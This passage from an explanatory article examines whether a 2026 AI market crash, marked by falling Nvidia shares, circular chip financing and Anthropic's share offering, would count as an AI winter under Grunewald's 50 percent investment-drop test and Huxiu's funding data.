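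In "circular" financing, a chip maker invests, for example, $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker can then report $10 billion in sales, though no outside customer has paid for anything. If some of the revenue behind the 143 percent estimate is investors' money circulating this way, data centres are less secure than they look. The Bank does not forecast a crash, and it credits AI investment with supporting global growth. But the 1980s boom never involved this much borrowing, so a bust today could hurt many people who never bought AI shares.

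### Whether a market crash would be an AI winter

Huxiu counted 58 public warnings of an AI bubble from central banks, international bodies and investment firms in 2025 and 2026, compared with fewer than ten in the decade before. In the partial crash that followed, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 47.5 percent between 6 October and 20 November 2026, as Bomey (2026) reports in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 17.9 percent.

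Nvidia's business was booming at the time. The company raised its revenue outlook for 2027, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026) reports that Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was 103 percent higher than a year earlier. Some of the fall had little to do with AI's prospects, since Nvidia was also dealing with a scandal over its chief executive, who left and later returned. Anthropic went public during the same period, on 19 November, and raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering ever. Its shares fell 8.5 percent the next day, but Anthropic already had the money. Raising that much would be very hard in an AI winter.

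Grunewald's 2023 test defines a winter as a fall of at least 50 percent in annual global AI investment. A drop from $100 billion to $45 billion would qualify, whatever happened to AI shares. If investment fell only to $80 billion, it would not be a winter even if AI shares lost 58 percent, the median loss in Gildea's busts. A slower fall from $100 billion to $70 billion and then $49 billion would presumably count too, because Grunewald measures some of his historical comparisons over two years.

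The test is clear, but it can give odd results. By Grunewald's own figures, corporate investment in AI fell 49 percent from 2014 to 2015, one point short of the threshold for a winter, yet hardly anyone remembers 2015 as a bad year for AI. Huxiu, using a Stanford series for private investment, finds no yearly fall larger than 22 percent since 2013. Because the choice of series could decide the result, one would have to make it before applying the test.

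A reader of Grunewald's post raised a different problem. The dot-com crash would probably have met such a test, even though internet use kept growing. Grunewald agreed that investment could halve without a real winter. He had deliberately made the test easy to meet, to show that he thought a winter was unlikely even by that standard. The test could also give a false alarm if companies finished building data centres, halved their spending and went on selling AI to a growing number of customers. Interest in AI would not have fallen, so there would be no winter by the usual definition.

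In March 2023 Grunewald put the chance of his test being met by 2030 at 5 percent. He made this forecast before most of the present spending and borrowing, so it should not be treated as a current estimate. He thought the most likely causes were larger models no longer improving, models failing to cope with unfamiliar situations, or developers running out of good data. The first had not happened by late 2026, and the second is close to what Kruer and Kapoor and colleagues are arguing about. Grunewald listed economic downturns only as a less likely cause, but today's debts make them look more important.

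A crash might not lead to an AI winter, also because investors who abandon one branch of AI usually move their money to another, according to Huxiu's study. In its sample, funding fell 86 percent for business-automation AI after 2021 and 67 percent for computer vision after 2020. Funding for companies building the most advanced general models rose from about $1.1 billion in 2022 to $93.1 billion in 2025.

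The totals only partly support this. Private investment in AI fell from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $104.3 billion in 2023, so some money left before a much larger amount arrived, and yearly totals can't show whether the later money came from the same investors. According to the article's summary, capital has never left AI as a whole, but there is an exception in the main text for the late 1980s, when both money and people left. Attendance at the AAAI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993.

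Investors would also find it harder now to move money between branches of AI. AI companies received 35.3 percent of American venture capital in 2021 and 82.7 percent in 2026. In the first eleven months of 2026, the companies building the most advanced models raised $294.2 billion in Huxiu's sample, while self-driving companies, whose funding had recovered strongly, raised $18.7 billion. If investors lost confidence in the leading models, self-driving companies could absorb only a small part of that money.
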